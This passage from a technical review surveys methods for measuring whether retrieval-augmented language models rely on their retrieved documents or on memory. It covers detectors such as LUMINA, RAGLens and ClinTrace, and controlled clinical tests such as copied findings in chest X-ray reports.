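where *l* is the layer's number, p is the final probability of the model's top token, p_l is the probability that layer *l* gives that token, and H_l is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the layer's prediction. Both sums leave out the last layer. The rate is high when the prediction settles late. Yeh and colleagues interpret this as the layers adding information from the weights. They also scale the rate down when the token in the answer was not the model's top choice.

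The score for each token is then

score = λ × internal − (1 − λ) × external,

with λ set to 0.5, and the score for the answer is the average over its tokens. A high score means that the internal measure is large compared with the effect of swapping the documents.

Yeh and colleagues checked whether the two halves work as intended. The external measure was higher for answers written with documents, and the internal measure was higher for answers written without them. These differences were highly significant, but they are averages over more than 65,000 tokens and give little evidence of whether the score for any one answer is right. The internal measure is less convincing than the external one, because a prediction could also settle late when the model has to work something out from a difficult document.

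The tests of LUMINA used four open models and two datasets. RAGTruth contains summaries, answers and descriptions of structured data, with the hallucinations marked by people, and HalluRAG contains questions about Wikipedia articles. The table compares LUMINA's AUROC with that of a much simpler score, the model's average uncertainty about each token.

| Model | RAGTruth: LUMINA / uncertainty | HalluRAG: LUMINA / uncertainty |
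|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.765 / 0.696 | 0.915 / 0.910 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.857 / 0.768 | 0.917 / 0.783 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.745 / 0.707 | not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 0.769 / 0.761 | 0.990 / 0.919 |

LUMINA outperformed the other methods in every comparison, but sometimes by very little. The HalluRAG results are also less reliable than they look, because the precision and recall that Yeh and colleagues report imply about 79 answers per model, of which only 10 to 20 were hallucinations. All four models are several generations old.

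Many of LUMINA's misses come from averaging over the whole answer. When GPT-5 sorted 50 missed hallucinations by cause, it attributed 64% to mostly faithful summaries, in which a few unsupported words barely changed the average. A long clinical summary would have the same problem if one dose came from the model's training instead of the documents. Among 50 false alarms, GPT-5 attributed 24% to poor documents, where the model either declined to answer or answered from its training. Some of these alarms may therefore have correctly detected that the model had stopped relying on the documents.

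LUMINA needs token probabilities and activations, which commercial models rarely provide. Yeh and colleagues therefore had one model score answers written by another, including answers from GPT-4. Llama2-7B ranked Llama3-8B's answers at least as well as Llama3-8B did itself. But Llama2-7B's probabilities can't show what Llama3-8B relied on. If a different model can rank the answers equally well, much of the signal probably comes from how well the text fits the documents.

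### Token probabilities with and without the documents

A simpler comparison removes the documents instead of replacing them. Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted to know how much an answer reveals about a private document in the prompt. Their "context influence" is

influence = Σ | log p(token with the context) − log p(token without it) |,

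where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. If the model gives "reduce" a probability of 95% with the guideline and 20% without it, that token contributes 1.56 nats. The persuasion score of Du and colleagues averages the same log ratio, with its sign, over all possible answers. Context influence needs only token probabilities, and it also works for part of a document, such as one passage or a few words.

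The most useful result for this topic from Flemings and colleagues comes from their comparison of two 1.3-billion-parameter models, GPT-Neo and OPT, on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts. Only GPT-Neo's training data included PubMed abstracts. They report no AUROC because they were not trying to detect hallucinations.

| Measure | OPT | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Context influence | 45.7 | 38.8 |
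| Answers that took at least half their tokens from the abstract | 47 | 54 |
| Answers with high word overlap with the abstract | 251 | 268 |

The last two rows are counts out of 1,000 answers. GPT-Neo's answers resembled the abstracts slightly more, although removing the abstracts affected them less. A score based on word overlap would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. However, familiarity with PubMed may explain only part of the gap in influence, since GPT-Neo also scored lower than OPT on news articles (77.9 against 85.2).

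They also produced something close to a dependence curve by giving OPT only the first part of each abstract. The context's influence was low with up to 32 tokens, rose until about 256, and then stayed roughly level. As with any truncation test, this partly reflects where the useful text was. When they removed pieces from different places in the full context, the early pieces had the most influence. Influence was concentrated in the first ten or so tokens of the answer, perhaps because the model could predict later words from what it had already written.

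The raw number is hard to compare between answers because it grows with the answer's length and, as Flemings and colleagues note, is lower for a confident model than for an unsure one. The absolute value also doesn't show whether the document made a token more or less likely. A sentence that contradicts the guideline could therefore show high influence if the guideline made it much less probable and the model wrote it anyway.

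Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, use a different property of the same two sets of probabilities. Their method, CK-PLUG, calculates a "confidence gain" at each token:

gain = entropy without the context − entropy with it.

The gain is positive when the context makes the model more certain and negative when it makes the model less certain. CK-PLUG treats a negative gain as a sign that the document conflicts with prior knowledge. In tests on general-knowledge questions with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, supporting documents clearly lowered the entropy. Documents edited to contradict the model tended to raise it, though the effect was weak for some models.

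An entropy gain near zero is a poor sign of reversion, because entropy measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, regardless of which answer ranks highest. If the model gives 500 mg a probability of 80% and 250 mg a probability of 20% without the guideline, and the guideline reverses these probabilities, the entropy is 0.72 bits both times. The gain is zero even though the guideline changed the top-ranked dose. If the guideline instead raises the probability of the dose that already ranked highest from 80% to 99%, the gain is 0.64 bits.

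CK-PLUG is designed to control the model, and it does this well. Where the gain is negative, it recalculates the next token from a weighted mix of the model's closed-book preferences and the change the document caused. With Llama3-8B and documents that contained false answers, 43.5% of recognisable answers came from memory without any intervention. Changing one weight moved that share to anywhere between 9.9% and 71.9%. Bi and colleagues do not report how accurately the gain identifies a conflict, so it cannot be compared with LUMINA on AUROC.

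### Activations and attention

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) searches the model's activations for signs of unsupported text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often name what a feature responds to, which is rarely possible with a single raw activation.

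The RAGLens detector calculates the features at every token and keeps each feature's highest value in the answer. It then selects the 1,000 features that carry the most information about whether annotators marked the answer as a hallucination. For each of these, it learns a curve that turns the feature's value into a contribution to the hallucination risk, and it adds the contributions together. Once trained, it can score a new answer without labels, but training requires many labelled examples.

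On RAGTruth, RAGLens reached an AUROC of 0.841 with Llama2-7B and 0.896 with Llama2-13B. On Dolly, a smaller set whose documents are relevant and accurate, it reached 0.876 and 0.857. RAGLens detectors trained on RAGTruth scored 0.73 to 0.80 on two sets of summaries, but detectors trained on one of those sets scored 0.533 and 0.467 on RAGTruth, which is close to chance. A hospital would need labelled examples from its own documents to know how well such a detector works on them.

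Some of the features are easy to interpret. One in Llama3.1-8B responds to numbers and dates that the documents don't support, such as "at the age of 34" when the source gives no age. When the researchers set this feature to a high value just before the number, the model wrote "an unspecified age". When they set it to zero, it wrote 25. So the feature affects whether the model invents details, at least in the few examples shown.

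That feature detects missing support rather than the use of memory. If the source had given the age as 34 and the model had also memorized it, there is no obvious reason the feature would activate. Xiong and colleagues found that RAGLens also detected hallucinations in answers written by other models. As with LUMINA, this suggests that the detector responds to a mismatch between an answer and its documents, regardless of what the model that wrote the answer relied on.

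Attention seems a more direct way to see what a model used. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check clinical summaries with a method called ClinTrace. For each token of the summary, ClinTrace averages the attention to every source token over all layers and attention components. It then adds up the attention within each source sentence and takes the largest total as the token's score. A summary sentence gets a low score if its tokens spread their attention across many source sentences.

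The researchers tested it on 1,603 chest X-ray reports and 1,662 doctor-patient conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the sources supported each part of the summaries. The comparison method measures how similar each part is to the closest source sentence.

| Model | Attention AUROC | Text similarity AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | 0.767 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-8B (general) | 0.586 | 0.697 |

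Attention worked about as well as comparing the texts for the medical model, but much worse for the general model. Even the general model's 0.586 overstates how well attention worked, because Yan and colleagues chose the best of six ways to combine the token scores. The method that worked best for the medical model gave 0.518 for the general model. The researchers suggest that medical training makes attention more informative, but they compared only two models, which also differ in other ways.

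Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of the medical model's output raised the faithful share of the rest from 61.7% to 72.6%. By these figures, this removed about 490 of the 1,150 unfaithful passages and left more than half of them in. For the general model, the faithful share rose only from 62.2% to about 64 or 65%.

Attention can also point to the right source sentences when the summary is wrong. In the medical model's output, ClinTrace identified exactly the right source sentences for 2,477 passages, but only 63% of those passages were faithful. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that attention is correlational and does not prove grounding, as the earlier example from *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* illustrated.

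### Why agreement between answers does not show grounding

Without access to probabilities or activations, a tester can ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. Agreement shows only that the model's answer is stable, although many systems treat it as confidence because a model that is guessing may give a different drug dose each time. A model can give the same dose five times because it reads the correct guideline, because it reads the wrong page, or because it has memorised an old dose.

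*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) calls one form of this problem "retrieval-state lock-in". The system repeatedly retrieves nothing, or the same wrong material, and the failure affects every sample. In one example, the question is which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian structure. The correct answer is Seti I, but the search settles on Ramesses II, who built a neighbouring temple, and the model answers "Ramesses II" in all five samples.

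The experiments tested GPT-4o-mini with an ordinary search for similar passages and with a graph search. The graph search followed links in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them, and could fall back on ordinary search. Julka took five answers to each question and called a wrong answer "silent" if the five showed no measurable disagreement. Across six question sets, 42% of the errors with graph search and 59% of those with ordinary search were silent, so no method based on disagreement can find them.

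The medical results vary a lot. On RealMedQA, a set of clinical questions with free-text answers, only 1 of the 12 errors with the graph search was silent. On PubMedQA, where the model answers "yes", "no" or "maybe", 67% of the 27 errors were silent. With only three possible answers, even an uncertain model will often give the same one five times. Taking more samples helps only a little. On 2WikiMultiHopQA with ordinary search, 79% of errors were silent with five samples and 68% with twenty.

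Julka then ran a stress test on RealMedQA that allowed only the graph search and disabled every fallback. About a third of the answers were wrong, and three measures of disagreement failed to detect them.

| Measure of disagreement | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning | 0.463 |
| Von Neumann entropy, based on the spread of the answers' embeddings | 0.248 |
| SD-UQ, Julka's own measure of that spread | 0.233 |

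An AUROC of 0.233 means that in about 77% of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct answer looked more uncertain. A clinician who trusted the most consistent answers would have done worse than one who chose at random. On the questions that both runs answered, the AUROC of SD-UQ was about 0.52 higher with the fallbacks on, although that comparison rests on very few errors in the normal run.

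The stress test was meant to make retrieval concentrate on the same material, but the retrieval logs show that the collapse came from missing evidence. Of the 66 wrong answers, 48 were silent, and in all 48 the search had returned nothing usable. Where it had returned something, SD-UQ worked well, with an AUROC of 0.79. Julka also reduced the overlap between the passages retrieved for different samples from 0.67 to 0.29, and this made no difference. The collapse therefore doesn't show that disagreement is useless whenever a search keeps finding the same passages.

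This makes the result more relevant to reversion. With no evidence, the model gave the same wrong answer every time, and Julka concludes that it was answering from memory. Some caution is needed, because independently sampled free-text answers are rarely so alike. Some of the 48 may have been stock replies saying that the information was missing, which would count as abstention. Either way, the simplest warning would have been a notice that the search had returned nothing.

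Such a notice would miss most of the silent errors in normal use. With the fallbacks on, there were 141 silent errors with the graph search. The logs recorded the type of retrieval for 89 of them, and in all 89 the search had returned something. The model may have copied the wrong material, as with Ramesses II, or ignored the material and answered from memory. Neither disagreement nor the retrieval log can distinguish these cases.

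Julka therefore adds two checks on the evidence. One uses a language model to judge whether each retrieved passage supports or contradicts the answer. The other checks whether links in the graph connect the subject of the question to the answer. In the stress test, the passage check had an AUROC of 0.721, mostly because it gave a neutral score whenever there were no passages. When there were passages, its AUROC was only 0.56.

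When answers were accepted only if they passed both checks and the five samples mostly agreed, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 91.9%, but only 7.7% of answers qualified. On RealMedQA, an automated judge marked all 48 accepted answers as correct, but 94.6% of all answers to those questions were correct, so 48 chosen at random would have included about 45 correct ones.

### When an answer only resembles its source

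Embedding similarity is among the signals that take the least computation. A program converts the answer and the documents into lists of numbers, as a search system does, and flags the answer if the lists are too far apart. This method needs only the text. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested a score that combines this similarity with two related measures: how strongly a language model judges that the documents imply the answer, and how many of the answer's words have a close match in the documents.

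Sinha set the alarm threshold so that the score would catch about 95% of hallucinations, then counted how many faithful answers it also flagged.

| Test set | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio, biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth, texts by six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval, answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

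A detector that flagged 95% of answers at random would catch 95% of hallucinations but also flag 95% of faithful answers. The score is therefore close to useless on RAGTruth and HaluEval. It carries some information on WikiBio, but the 50% is a rough figure because only about 19 of the 238 biographies were accurate. The perfect result on swapped answers may not carry over to real errors, because an answer to a different question is easy to recognise as out of place, while a real error may differ from the source by a single word or number.

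More advanced embeddings did no better. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large also flagged every faithful HaluEval answer. A combination of two models trained to judge whether one text implies another flagged 57% of them, which is poor but clearly better than chance. GPT-4o-mini, asked directly whether the documents supported the answer, flagged only 7%. It caught only 67% of the hallucinations, but Sinha estimates that embeddings catching the same share would flag about 78% of faithful answers.

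These results seem to conflict with the AUROC of 0.764 that Yan and colleagues found for text similarity in clinical summaries. The threshold may explain part of the difference, because catching 95% of errors is much harder than ranking most pairs correctly. The kinds of error may also differ. An invented sentence, such as advice the doctor never gave, will often have no close match in the source, but a sentence that changes 250 mg to 500 mg will still match the source almost perfectly.

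### Which signals measure dependence

Measuring whether an answer depends on the evidence requires changing the evidence. If one model reads a dose in the guideline and another recalls the same dose from memory, any score calculated only from the answer and the guideline must be the same for both. Embedding similarity therefore can't detect reversion in this case, and neither can a language model judge, however accurately it assesses faithfulness.

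| Signal | Access | AUROC for unsupported text | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context influence | Token probabilities | None reported | Dependence |
| CK-PLUG's confidence gain | Token probabilities | None reported | Change in certainty |
| LUMINA | Token probabilities and activations | 0.745 to 0.990 | A mix of dependence and late-settling predictions |
| RAGLens | Activations and labelled examples | 0.841 to 0.896 | Lack of support in the documents |
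| ClinTrace | Attention | 0.586 to 0.767 | Where the model directed its attention |
| Embedding similarity | Text | 0.697 to 0.764 in clinical summaries | Resemblance |

The table omits agreement between samples because Julka's AUROCs measure how well it detects wrong answers, whether or not the documents supported them. It also fits neither group of signals, since it measures how stable the answers are and is calculated without the documents.

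Context influence and the external half of LUMINA come closest to measuring dependence. Both compare the model's probabilities under different evidence, which can reveal a partial effect that a single written answer would not show. However, they measure only how probable one particular answer becomes and don't check what the model would have written instead. A document could make "250 mg" far more probable even if the model would answer "250 mg" in both conditions. Low influence is also ambiguous when the model had already learned the guideline's content.

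The signals with the best detection results may not be the best at finding reversion, because none of the AUROCs above measures how well a score distinguishes answers based on the documents from answers based on memory. Researchers could test this for LUMINA or context influence by running them on answers of both kinds to the edited passages that Abbas and colleagues used, which make it possible to tell which source an answer came from.

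## Controlled tests of clinical retrieval systems

A medical retrieval system may ignore a guideline it should have followed, or make the opposite mistake and copy a finding that belongs to another patient. Researchers have found signs of both failures by varying the evidence a system receives, but most of their experiments could reveal only one.

### Right answers after a failed search

In RAG-X, Sivakumar and colleagues check whether the retrieved passages contain the answer and whether the response adheres to them. The first check accepts an exact match, an 80% word overlap or a sufficiently similar sentence. A response passes the second if a language model rates its adherence at 0.7 or higher out of 1. For their best system, the 59 preventive-care questions divide as follows.

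| Answer found in the passages | Response adhered to the passages | RAG-X label | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effective use | 29 |
| Yes | No | Information blindness | 5 |
| No | Yes | Hallucination, or lucky guess | 20 |
| No | No | Correct rejection | 5 |

Neither check measures whether the answer was right, and the label "correct rejection" is particularly misleading. It covers any response that departs from useless passages, whether or not the model abstained. A model that openly answered from memory after a failed search would still count as a success.

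The best-known RAG-X result is a 14-point gap between apparent and grounded success. This is the share of correct answers (71%) minus the share of questions for which the search found the answer (57.6%). These shares correspond to about 42 correct answers and 34 successful searches, so at least eight correct answers followed a failed search. The number could be as high as 25, the total number of failed searches. Effective use is closer to what "grounded" suggests, and subtracting its share instead gives a gap of 22 points.

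Some of these answers may not have come from memory, because the matching rules can miss an answer that a passage states in other words. Comparing each lucky guess with the model's closed-book answer to the same question would help show which answers came from memory.

More evidence did not always help. The Llama model in this system got 35% right closed-book, 71% with three passages and 54% with the entire guideline document. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with the entire document (47%) than closed-book (50%).

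Training can make a model more accurate while leaving more of its claims unsupported. *MedAgent-R1* tests a medical search model before and after training that rewarded only correct final answers. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with a citation that did not support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. When the reward also required every claim to follow from its cited source, that share was 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%. The two trained models are almost equally accurate, so comparing them on accuracy alone would not reveal the difference in how well their claims are supported.

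### Following the evidence through the system

Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts evaluate how models used retrieved evidence to answer 100 patient questions and 100 exam-style cases. The experts made 80,482 judgements about which passages supported the 1,924 facts that adequate responses had to contain, which passages the models cited, and whether the responses were accurate and complete. The facts came from expert-written answers. The experts who rated the responses did not know which model had written each one or whether the model had used retrieval.

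Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant. On average, the sixteen passages retrieved for a question together covered 40.7% of the required facts. Both models also used the relevant passages poorly. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B cited 27.4%.

With ordinary retrieval, the share of responses with no factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o's drop is a net 12 responses out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on factuality, so its exact size is uncertain. The share of individual statements that were factual fell by less than two percentage points for both models.

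The results on omissions are more informative. The table shows how completely responses covered the required facts, grouped by what happened to the evidence for each fact.

| Supporting passage | GPT-4o: without / with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B: without / with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% / 66.8% | 51.9% / 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% / 58.8% | 52.0% / 50.7% |
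| Not retrieved | 58.1% / 56.4% | 46.7% / 39.4% |

The top two rows are partly circular, because a model that includes a fact is more likely to cite the passage containing it. The bottom row doesn't have this problem. When a passage was missing, Llama-3.1-8B covered its facts 7.3 points less completely than it did without retrieval, so it wasn't simply reverting to prior knowledge. For such a model, a failed search can produce a worse answer than no search. Llama-3.1-8B left out facts it had known, apparently because the other passages led it to write about other things.

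Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both stages. To improve the search, they had each model answer the question without documents and used its reasoning and answer as the search query. To remove irrelevant passages, they trained a small model on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgements. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with no retrieval, in percentage points.

| Model | Five medical question sets: ordinary / improved | Published clinical cases: ordinary / improved |
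|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 / +6.6 | −0.3 / +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 / +2.6 | −0.7 / +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 / +0.5 | −2.2 / +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 / −1.0 | −5.0 / −1.0 |

The improved system beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models tested, and each repair contributed to the gain. The weakest models gained most, while GPT-5.4 still did slightly better with no documents than with the improved system. In a check of 27 published cases, experts still judged that 36.3% of the passages the improved system cited were irrelevant.

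Searching with the model's own answer makes it harder to measure how much the model depends on the retrieved documents. In one child's case, the model's initial suggestion was parvovirus, so the system searched for evidence on parvovirus and missed the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection. When prior knowledge influences the choice of evidence in this way, the final answer can agree with both the documents and the closed-book answer, and removing the documents may not change it.

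### Whether the search or the model is at fault

In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the failure to the models. They tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions, using four search methods and four libraries. On the seven sets with free-text answers, the best library raised the average score for word overlap with the reference answer by at most 1.2 points out of 100. On the three multiple-choice sets, retrieval usually lowered accuracy. Mistral-7B's accuracy, for example, fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the library.

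Retrieving from a library of Yahoo Answers posts worked about as well as retrieving from one of PubMed abstracts. This could happen if the models did not use the retrieved text, or if neither library contained much of the information they needed. Kim and colleagues' relevance figures make the second explanation plausible.

To separate the two explanations, Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected 100 research questions for which a language model judged that every search method had found enough information to answer. They then mixed 20 unrelated documents into the retrieved ones. The following accuracies are for keyword search.

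| Model | No documents | Relevant documents | With 20 unrelated documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

The two Llama models clearly used the relevant documents, but the Qwen models gained nothing from them. This supports the claim that good evidence alone isn't enough. It does not show that the Qwen models ignored their documents. A model that ignored them should score about the same in all three columns, but both Qwen models scored lower once the unrelated text was added. "Weak use of evidence" may therefore mean misreading the evidence or failing to find it among other text. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure evidence use directly.

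The last column doesn't show reversion either, since every model scored below its closed-book level. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "maybe", so random guessing would get about 33%. Some models may have abstained by answering "maybe", which would usually count as an error.

Unrelated text sometimes does less damage. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) varies only the medical reference pages supplied to a diagnostic system. On 200 cases, the newer Qwen3.8-27B got 63.0% right with no pages, 64.0% with random pages, 67.0% with pages from a keyword search and 75.5% with a method that also followed links between pages. Random pages made almost no difference and accuracy rose as the search improved, as one would hope to see in a system that uses good evidence and disregards the rest.

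Retrieval also works well when the library is known to contain the answer. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 questions about the German guideline for oral cavity cancer, with and without passages from it. The search found the right passage for 92% of questions. With the passages, the share of answers containing false or invented content fell from 42% to 4%, and average accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose by 0.94 points for Mistral and by 0.30 for GPT-5, which had less room to improve. The GPT-5 gain could have been due to chance.

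Those ratings were not fully independent, because the human reviewers could still tell 98.5% of the time which answers had used the guideline, even though the researchers had removed the citations. Vollmer and colleagues therefore rely more on the search logs and an automated judge, though they concede that the judge may share the reviewers' bias. The drop in false content is so large that bias probably doesn't explain all of it. In a further condition, they gave DeepSeek exactly the right section of the guideline, and its answers averaged 4.96 out of 5 for accuracy, with no false content.

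These studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Retrieval helped most when the questions came from a known document and the search could find it. It helped least when the system searched large general libraries for help with exam questions that the models could often answer already. A hospital's own protocols are much more like the cancer guideline than like those libraries, provided someone keeps them current.

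### Copying other patients' findings

Reports from other patients can suggest what to look for but can't establish what is wrong with the patient being examined. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5, a general model that reads images and text, write reports on 100 chest X-rays. The model received either the X-ray alone, the X-ray with reports from three similar-looking X-rays, or the X-ray with three deliberately mismatched reports. Clinical F1 measures how well the findings in the generated report agree with the radiologist's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

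| Reports supplied with the image | Clinical F1 | Outputs with an unsupported finding that also appeared in the supplied reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 0% |
| From similar X-rays | 0.402 | 76% |
| Mismatched | 0.043 | 98% |

The top row is necessarily 0% because the model had no reports to copy from. To estimate how often findings would match by chance, Idoko and colleagues compared the image-only outputs with the reports the model would have received. The match rate was 18%, far below 76% or 98%.

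The model also copied whole phrases. When it was given reports from similar X-rays, 95% of its outputs contained at least eight consecutive words from a supplied report that were absent from the radiologist's report. The longest such passage was 70 words. The copied details included the position of another patient's catheter and the statement "right breast is absent".

Copying could explain nearly all of the doubling in F1, which would have looked like a success if the experiment had included only the relevant reports. On average, about 27% of the findings in the retrieved reports applied to the new X-ray, and for abnormal X-rays the reports covered about 60% of the true findings. A program that listed every finding in the retrieved reports without looking at the image would therefore have an F1 of roughly 0.38. When the model was given mismatched reports, which shared no labelled findings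 with the X-ray, its score fell almost to zero, so it can't have been relying much on the image.

Ordinary searches returned many of the harmful reports. For 24 of the 28 X-rays with no labelled disease, the search returned at least one abnormal report. Idoko and colleagues suggest that the search mostly matched anatomy and how the image was taken rather than disease. Similarity scores did not help identify the risk, because the rate of copied, unsupported findings was 84% among the quarter of X-rays with the closest matches and 80% among the quarter with the most distant.

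Selecting reports by whether their findings agreed with the X-ray worked much better, removing 61% of the unsupported findings from the supplied reports without losing any useful ones. However, this filter used the radiologist's findings, which a working system wouldn't have. When Idoko and colleagues replaced them with findings the model made from the image alone, the remaining reports covered only 16% of the true findings.

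The study is small, with 100 X-rays from only 27 patients, and LLaVA-1.5 is an old model that was not trained specifically for radiology. A model that reads images better might copy less. Even so, the example shows how a model can ignore one source because it is copying another. LLaVA-1.5 depended almost entirely on the retrieved reports and hardly at all on the image, which should have decided the answer.

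### Similar patients without their words

*Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (Shafiq, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, which uses laboratory values, vital signs and ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to predict 1,443 outcomes for emergency patients, including diagnoses, intensive-care admission and death. For each patient, PRISM retrieves the three past cases with the most similar clinical measurements and the three with the most similar ECGs. It averages the embeddings within each group and gives the two averages to its language model, which never receives the retrieved patients' records as text.

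The researchers compared real neighbours with randomly chosen ones and with embeddings set to zero. The scores are AUROCs for predicting the outcomes.

| Neighbours | Main test set | Second hospital, after local training |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.9092 | 0.8611 |
| Random | 0.8995 | 0.8280 |
| Set to zero | 0.8993 | 0.8301 |

Using real neighbours instead of random ones raised AUROC by 0.97 points (hundredths of AUROC) on the main set and 3.31 points at the second hospital, but by only 0.05 points in a further test that separated patients by time. The random neighbours occupy the same positions in the prompt, so extra input alone can't explain the differences.

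The advantage on the main set was also uneven. Real neighbours did better on 701 outcomes and worse on 633, with 109 ties. An imbalance at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.067). By comparison, removing the patient's current ECG lowered the AUROC by 1.61 points. The system seems to rely modestly on similar patients and more on the patient's own measurements, which is sensible.

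The 3.31 points at the second hospital may overstate the value of the neighbours, because Shafiq and colleagues swapped them there only at test time, in a model trained with real ones. On the main set, they trained a separate model for each condition, so the one with random neighbours could learn to ignore them. The test at the second hospital therefore measured how much a trained model relied on its neighbours, rather than how much they were needed, which the retraining on the main set measured.

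PRISM could still be vulnerable to bad retrieval, even though it depended little on the neighbours it retrieved. Its test used random neighbours, which carry little information, whereas the mismatched X-ray reports consistently pointed to the wrong findings. A comparable test would supply PRISM with neighbours who resemble the patient but had the opposite outcome.

### Errors in patient records

A patient's own record should strongly influence the answer, but here too an accuracy score may not show whether it does. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) describes a system that predicts outcomes from hospital records through two routes, one that processes the overall record and one that looks up individual events. Removing the event lookup did not detectably change the AUROC. The system may have ignored those events or found the same information through the other route. Removing the part of training that rewarded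 supported evidence also left the AUROC about the same, but the evidence the system then listed was less predictive of the outcome on its own.

Editing a decisive detail gives a clearer answer. *MedEinst* (2026) changes one item in a patient's history, for example from a previous collapsed lung to a previous clot in a deep vein, and keeps the long description of the symptoms the same. If the change alters the correct diagnosis but the model repeats its original one, the model has probably followed the familiar overall picture and given the decisive detail too little weight.

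Copying is harder to judge in clinical records, because the task is often to repeat what a record contains. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, studied what happens when one AI writes notes that another summarises. They had a model rewrite a passage in each of 300 hospital admission records. They then made a second version that also mentioned an unconfirmed diagnosis as a possibility. They counted a diagnosis as carried forward only if it appeared in the summary of the second version but not in the summary of the first.

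The main summarising model carried forward 24.6% of the added diagnoses that commonly accompany the patient's main condition and 16.1% of those that rarely do. It almost always described them as possible, so its summaries were faithful to the records. Standard quality scores did not detectably change. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and considered only 14 of the added diagnoses unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care.

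Liu and colleagues also ran a stepwise dilution test, adding notes until they made up 5 to 50% of the record. AI-written summaries of earlier notes lowered the quality of the final summary, and the effect grew as more were added. Copied human notes and standard boilerplate of the same length had little effect. Having a model reword the copied human notes without changing their content made no difference, so the harm came from the content of the AI summaries and not from their length or style. The effect was small, about half the normal variation between two runs, and a dilution test that used only boilerplate would have missed it.

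### Which test suits which task

Whether a system should change its answer when its evidence is altered depends on what it is used for. A dosing tool should change its answer when a trusted guideline changes, but an X-ray tool should not report a tumour just because another patient had one. A hospital therefore has to decide which source should determine the answer before it chooses a test.

| Task | To detect ignored evidence | To detect copying |
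|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Edit the recommendation by a realistic amount | Supply related pages that don't answer the question |
| Patient records | Change a decisive detail everywhere it appears | Insert an unsupported diagnosis |
| Imaging | Change the image and keep the retrieved reports | Keep the image and supply reports with other findings |

For literature search, random documents are an easy first check, but testing a model that may be able to answer without the documents requires the edited recommendation. A test for copying should use the kind of related pages a real search would return, such as a page on a similar drug, rather than absurd ones like the trial reports on mustard gas that Mo and colleagues used.

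A model normally has no stored information about an individual patient, so if it ignores the record, it is more likely to revert to what is usual for patients in general. In the dosing example, a tester could change the eGFR from 25 to 90 throughout the record and check whether the recommended dose rises from 250 to 500 mg. If the tool gives 500 mg both times, it has probably ignored the patient's kidney function.

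When a model writes a report on an image, ignoring the retrieved reports may be harmless, but ignoring the image never is. Idoko and colleagues kept the image fixed and changed the retrieved reports, which exposed copying from those reports. Changing the image while keeping the reports fixed would test directly whether the image affects the output. Either test should include many normal X-rays, because any finding copied into a healthy patient's report is a false alarm.

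## Measurements on clinical tools in use

In controlled tests, researchers choose which documents the model receives. For retrieval tools already in clinical use, normally only the company or hospital running the tool can do that, so most published measurements of these tools assess answer quality. One group did check how a deployed system used its sources and found a failure that a test of evidence dependence would miss.

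### Real evidence about the wrong drug

Suppose a clinician asks a retrieval-augmented tool how well a new drug works against a type of leukaemia. The search finds little about that drug but returns a trial of an older one for the same disease. The tool replies that 45% of patients responded, and cites the trial. The 45% figure is in the trial, but it describes patients who took the older drug.

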